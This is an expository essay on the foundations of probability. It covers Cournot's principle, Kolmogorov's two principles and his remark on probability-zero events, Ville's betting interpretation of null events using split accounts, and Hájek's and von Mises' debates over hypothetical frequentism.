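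Some strings arouse suspicion even if nobody named them beforehand. A hundred heads in a row would make almost anyone doubt the coin, although that string is exactly as probable as any other. In *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, Bienvenu and Shen (2009) quote Laplace's explanation that we mentally sort strings into regular and irregular ones, and the regular ones are far rarer. We can make this precise by counting descriptions. There are fewer than 2⁵⁰ descriptions shorter than 50 binary digits, so fewer than one in 2⁵⁰ of the strings of 100 results can have such a description. "All heads" has one, and somebody could easily have named it beforehand.

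"Finitely many heads" is a single event with a short description, so anyone who accepts Cournot's principle should predict before the first toss that it won't happen. But nobody can check this prediction, because after any number of tosses, even a billion tails in a row, the coin may still land heads infinitely often or never again.

### Kolmogorov's two principles

Kolmogorov's 1933 book has only two pages on how probabilities relate to experience, which Shafer and Vovk translate in full. He offered two principles:

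- Principle A: if we repeat an experiment many times, we can be practically certain that an event's frequency will differ only slightly from its probability.
- Principle B: if an event's probability is very small, we can be practically certain that it will not happen on a single trial.

Principle B is Cournot's principle, and it seems to make Principle A unnecessary. Suppose we treat n tosses as one large trial. By the weak law of large numbers, the share of heads is very unlikely to be far from one half if n is large, so Principle B lets us predict that it will be close to one half. Vovk points out that this step requires Principle B to apply to the whole series, not just to each toss. He thinks Kolmogorov kept Principle A because it let him measure probabilities and motivate his first five axioms.

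Kolmogorov then added a puzzling remark about events of probability zero. By Principle B, he wrote, such an event is practically impossible on one particular trial, but this "by no means implies" that it won't occur in a long enough series. Principle A implies only that its frequency in n trials will be very small, and it might be 1/n.

Most probabilists today would expect the opposite. Suppose a dart has probability zero of hitting the exact centre of a board on each throw. By finite additivity, the probability of at least one hit in n throws is at most the sum of n zeros, which is zero, whether or not the throws are independent. So if Principle B applies to the whole series, a hit is as impossible in practice in a million throws as in one. Under finite additivity alone, the remark could still be true if nobody fixes the number of throws in advance. But countable additivity gives a hit probability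 zero even in an endless series, so Vovk concludes that the remark is inconsistent with Kolmogorov's sixth axiom.

It is consistent with the other five axioms, the only ones Kolmogorov had introduced by that point in the book. To prove this, Vovk constructs a finitely but not countably additive probability for an endless series of trials. We draw a whole number k from the infinite lottery in which every set of numbers has probability 0 or 1, and make trial k the only success.

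- Each trial has probability zero of success, because each single number has probability zero in the lottery.
- Success at some trial has probability one, because the lottery always produces a number.
- If a fixed finite number of trials settles an event, its probability is the same as if every trial were certain to fail. It follows that the trials are independent.

Someone who waits for the first success will almost surely see it. If it comes at trial n, they have seen one success in n trials, which is the frequency 1/n that Kolmogorov mentioned. But they will almost surely still be waiting at any trial we name in advance, even trial 10¹⁰⁰. De Finetti's coin has the same structure, with fair tosses in place of the certain failures.

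We could also save the remark by denying that Principle B applies to a series of trials as a whole. Vovk finds this too restrictive, since it is hard to see why the theory shouldn't apply to a series of experiments. Kolmogorov himself may have had second thoughts. In the second Russian edition (1974), he and his former student Albert Shiryaev dropped both the words "by no means" and the example of 1/n.

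### Getting rich if a null event happens

In his doctoral thesis in the 1930s, the French mathematician Jean Ville explained zero probability in terms of betting. A gambler starts with £1. Before each toss they can bet any part of their money on heads or tails at even odds, but they can't borrow. By Ville's theorem for a fair coin, an event has probability zero if and only if the gambler has a strategy that makes their money grow without limit whenever the event happens (Ruf, Larsson and colleagues, 2022, *A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes*).

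One half of the theorem follows from what we now call Ville's inequality. Fair bets leave the gambler's expected wealth at £1, so the probability of ever reaching £C is at most 1/C. If a strategy makes the gambler's wealth grow without limit whenever an event happens, then it passes every £C when the event happens. The event's probability is therefore at most 1/C for every C, so it must be zero.

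For the other half, we start with events settled by a fixed number of tosses. If such an event has probability p, some strategy turns £1 into £1/p whenever it happens. Take "exactly two heads in the first three tosses", which has probability 3/8. The gambler bets so that their wealth is always 8/3 times the event's current probability. That probability goes to 1/2 if the first toss is heads and to 1/4 if it is tails, so they bet 33p on heads and end up with £1.33 or 67p. They continue in the same way and finish with £2.67 if the event happens. To beat a null event, the gambler combines strategies of this kind for events that contain it and have smaller and smaller probabilities.

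To bet against finitely many heads, the gambler splits the £1 into accounts numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, putting £1/2ᵏ⁺¹ into account k. The amounts are 50p, 25p, 12.5p and so on, which add up to £1. Account k stays idle until toss k is over. The gambler then stakes everything in it on tails at every toss, so the first head after toss k empties the account.

Suppose the last head comes at toss 5. Accounts 0 to 4 are empty, but account 5 still has its original £1/64, which doubles at every later toss.

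| After toss | Account 5 | All accounts together |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (the last head) | £0.016 | £0.031 |
| 11 | £1 | £1.33 |
| 21 | £1,024 | £1,365 |
| 31 | £1,048,576 | £1,398,101 |

Sixteen tosses after the last head, account 5 alone holds more than 1,000 times the gambler's whole starting capital. More generally, if the last head comes at toss k, account k reaches £1,024 after k + 11 more tosses. If there are no heads, account 0 reaches £1,024 after 11 tosses.

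The gambler never goes into debt, but this strategy does very badly on most sequences. Just after a head at toss n, the gambler has only £1/2ⁿ left, which for n = 20 is about a ten-thousandth of a penny.

### What the accounts replace

Each account is for one event of the form "no heads after toss k". Finite additivity is enough to show that each event is null, but the direct proof needed countable additivity to combine them. In the betting version, the gambler combines them by splitting the £1 among the accounts. If a fortune grows without limit, so does any fixed positive fraction of it, so the split only has to give every account a positive share, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … does.

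Shafer and Vovk (2001), in *The Bounded Strong Law of Large Numbers*, prove a general version for a list of events E₁, E₂, E₃, …. If, for each event, the gambler has a strategy that makes unlimited money whenever that event fails, then they also have a single strategy that does so whenever at least one of the events fails. Vovk, in *Laws of probabilities in efficient markets*, calls this step "analogous to using σ-additivity", another name for countable additivity. *Game-theoretic Brownian motion* (2008) uses the same division into accounts for upper probabilities and treats the resulting addition rule as obvious.

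For any single sequence of tosses, there is a strategy that doubles the gambler's money at every toss if that sequence occurs. But the gambler has to choose a strategy before the tossing, and can't split £1 among the strategies for all the sequences, because there are uncountably many and only countably many can get a positive share. The betting game therefore includes Cournot's condition that somebody names the event in advance. Shafer recommends testing probabilities by betting partly because "you must bet before you see the outcomes".

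De Finetti would not have to accept this as an argument for countable additivity, even though it avoids his objection to adding up infinitely many bets. Only n accounts bet on toss n, and they amount to one bet of finite size. But a believer in de Finetti's coin can agree that every bet is fair and still be certain that the gambler will eventually become infinitely rich. These beliefs are consistent because, for any toss we name in advance, the believer is also certain that the last head comes after it. Ville's inequality fails for this believer, who gives the gambler a probability of at most 1/1,000 of reaching £1,000 by any fixed toss, but a probability of one of reaching it eventually.

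We need a further assumption to exclude de Finetti's coin. Shafer and Vovk's "fundamental interpretative hypothesis" is that the gambler can't become infinitely rich without risking bankruptcy. They keep it outside the mathematics, as something we may or may not adopt for a particular series of events. The hypothesis serves the same purpose as Cournot's principle, and anyone who doubts countable additivity can doubt it too. Some betting games don't even guarantee that strategies can be combined. *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025) describes games in which a sequence of strategies may come ever closer to a goal that no single strategy reaches, and cites a continuity condition that prevents this.

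Someone who does accept countable additivity can use the strategy to test the coin. Before the first toss, they announce that they will stop treating the coin as fair if the gambler's wealth ever reaches £1,000. If the coin is fair, the probability of this is at most 1/1,000. If heads comes up only finitely many times, the wealth is certain to reach £1,000, and a finite record will show when it does. Ruf and colleagues explain how statisticians use the same method to test other hypotheses. But reaching £1,000 doesn't confirm that there will be no more heads. Sixteen tails in a row are evidence that the coin is unfair, but toss 22 could still land heads.

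All null events have the same probability, but the gambler needs different strategies against them. If the share of heads stays above one half, the gambler can make an account grow by betting a fixed fraction of it on heads at every toss. With a fraction of one tenth, £1 becomes about £3.4 million after 600 heads and 400 tails. Shafer and Vovk prove the strong law by dividing the money among infinitely many accounts with smaller and smaller betting fractions, some used to bet on heads and others on tails. The strategy works even if an opponent sees each bet before choosing the result, so the proof needs no assumption about how the results arise. *On a simple strategy weakly forcing the strong law of large numbers* replaces these accounts with a strategy based on the average of the past results.

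### Probability as a long-run frequency

Frequentists connect probability with observation more directly by defining it as a frequency. The frequency in a finite series doesn't work well as a definition, because heads can't make up exactly half of three tosses. Hypothetical frequentists therefore say that a coin's probability of heads is 1/2 if and only if the share of heads would converge to 1/2 if somebody tossed the coin forever. Hájek rejects this definition in *Fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism*.

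Several of his arguments concern what an endless series of tosses could look like. A fair coin could land heads every time, so that the share of heads converges to 1, or only finitely many times, so that it converges to 0. The share could also fail to converge. *Empirical Measures and Strong Laws of Large Numbers in Categorical Probability* (Fritz, Gonda and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that we can write as one head, one tail, 2 heads, 4 tails, 8 heads, 16 tails and so on, where the share keeps swinging between about 2/3 and about 1/3. If a fair coin might produce any of these sequences, we can say at most that the share would very probably converge to one half, not that it would converge to one half.

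The limit can also depend on the order of the tosses. If heads and tails alternate forever, the share of heads converges to 1/2. Since there are infinitely many of each, we can list the same results in a repeating pattern of two heads and one tail, and the share then converges to 2/3. A frequentist has to explain why one order gives the probability and the other doesn't.

A frequentist who ignores the exceptions because the strong law gives them probability zero has to explain that zero as a frequency too. They would need an endless series of experiments, each an endless series of tosses, in which the share of experiments with exceptional results converges to zero. That share could also fail to converge to zero. And a limiting frequency of zero doesn't mean an event never happens, because an event that happens at trials 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has a limiting frequency of zero but happens infinitely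 often. This may be part of the background to Kolmogorov's remark, since he said he had largely followed the frequentist Richard von Mises in explaining how probability applies to the world.

The reply also depends on countable additivity, and de Finetti told Fréchet that limiting frequencies can violate it. To apply his example to the larger series, suppose that the last head comes at toss 1 in the first experiment, at toss 2 in the second, and so on. Each position of the last head then has a limiting frequency of zero, but the event of getting finitely many heads has a limiting frequency of one, because it happens in every experiment. A frequentist therefore can't use the direct proof to show that this event has probability zero.

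Two events can each have a long-run frequency even though a simple combination of them has none. Suppose one coin alternates between heads and tails, and a second coin copies it and does the opposite in alternating blocks of tosses. If each block is twice as long as the last, each coin lands heads half the time in the long run. But both land heads together on half the tosses in the copying blocks and never in the others, so the frequency of "both heads" keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 1/6.

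Von Mises dealt with the exceptions differently, by basing probability on "collectives", endless sequences that meet two conditions. The share of heads must converge, and it must converge to the same limit among tosses selected by any rule that uses only earlier results. Strict alternation fails the second condition, because every even-numbered toss gives the same result. If a coin lands heads only finitely many times and its tosses form a collective, its probability of heads is zero, so it isn't an exception to a probability of 1/2. This definition rules out sequences with the wrong limit, but it also makes it contradictory to say that a coin with probability 1/2 might land heads only finitely many times. Anyone who thinks that the coin's physical symmetry makes it fair, however the tosses turn out, will reject the definition.

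Von Mises's conditions also need a restriction on the selection rules. If every rule is allowed, one of them will pick out exactly the tosses that land heads, so no sequence with a limit of one half is a collective. Bienvenu and Shen describe how Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1930s by proving that for any countable list of rules, uncountably many sequences meet both conditions. Ville then showed that the conditions are too weak, because for any such list there is a collective with a limit of one half in which tails never outnumber heads. Such sequences form a null event, and a gambler has a strategy that wins on all of them.

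Steeger (2024), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, defends a more modest use of limits by distinguishing an idealization, which is a separate model that resembles its target, from an approximation, which is an inexact description of the target itself. Steeger accepts that Hájek's arguments are strong objections to treating hypothetical frequencies as idealizations, but denies that they are objections to treating them as approximations. If "the limit is one half" is only an inexact description of long finite series, the frequentist needn't say what an endless series would look like. Kolmogorov similarly told Fréchet in 1939 that only a finite version of collectives could be true to experience, though he didn't think anyone could make it mathematically rigorous. But the frequency in a long finite series can also be far from one half, since 1,000 fair tosses all land tails with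 probability 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰. To predict that this won't happen, a frequentist still needs Cournot's principle.
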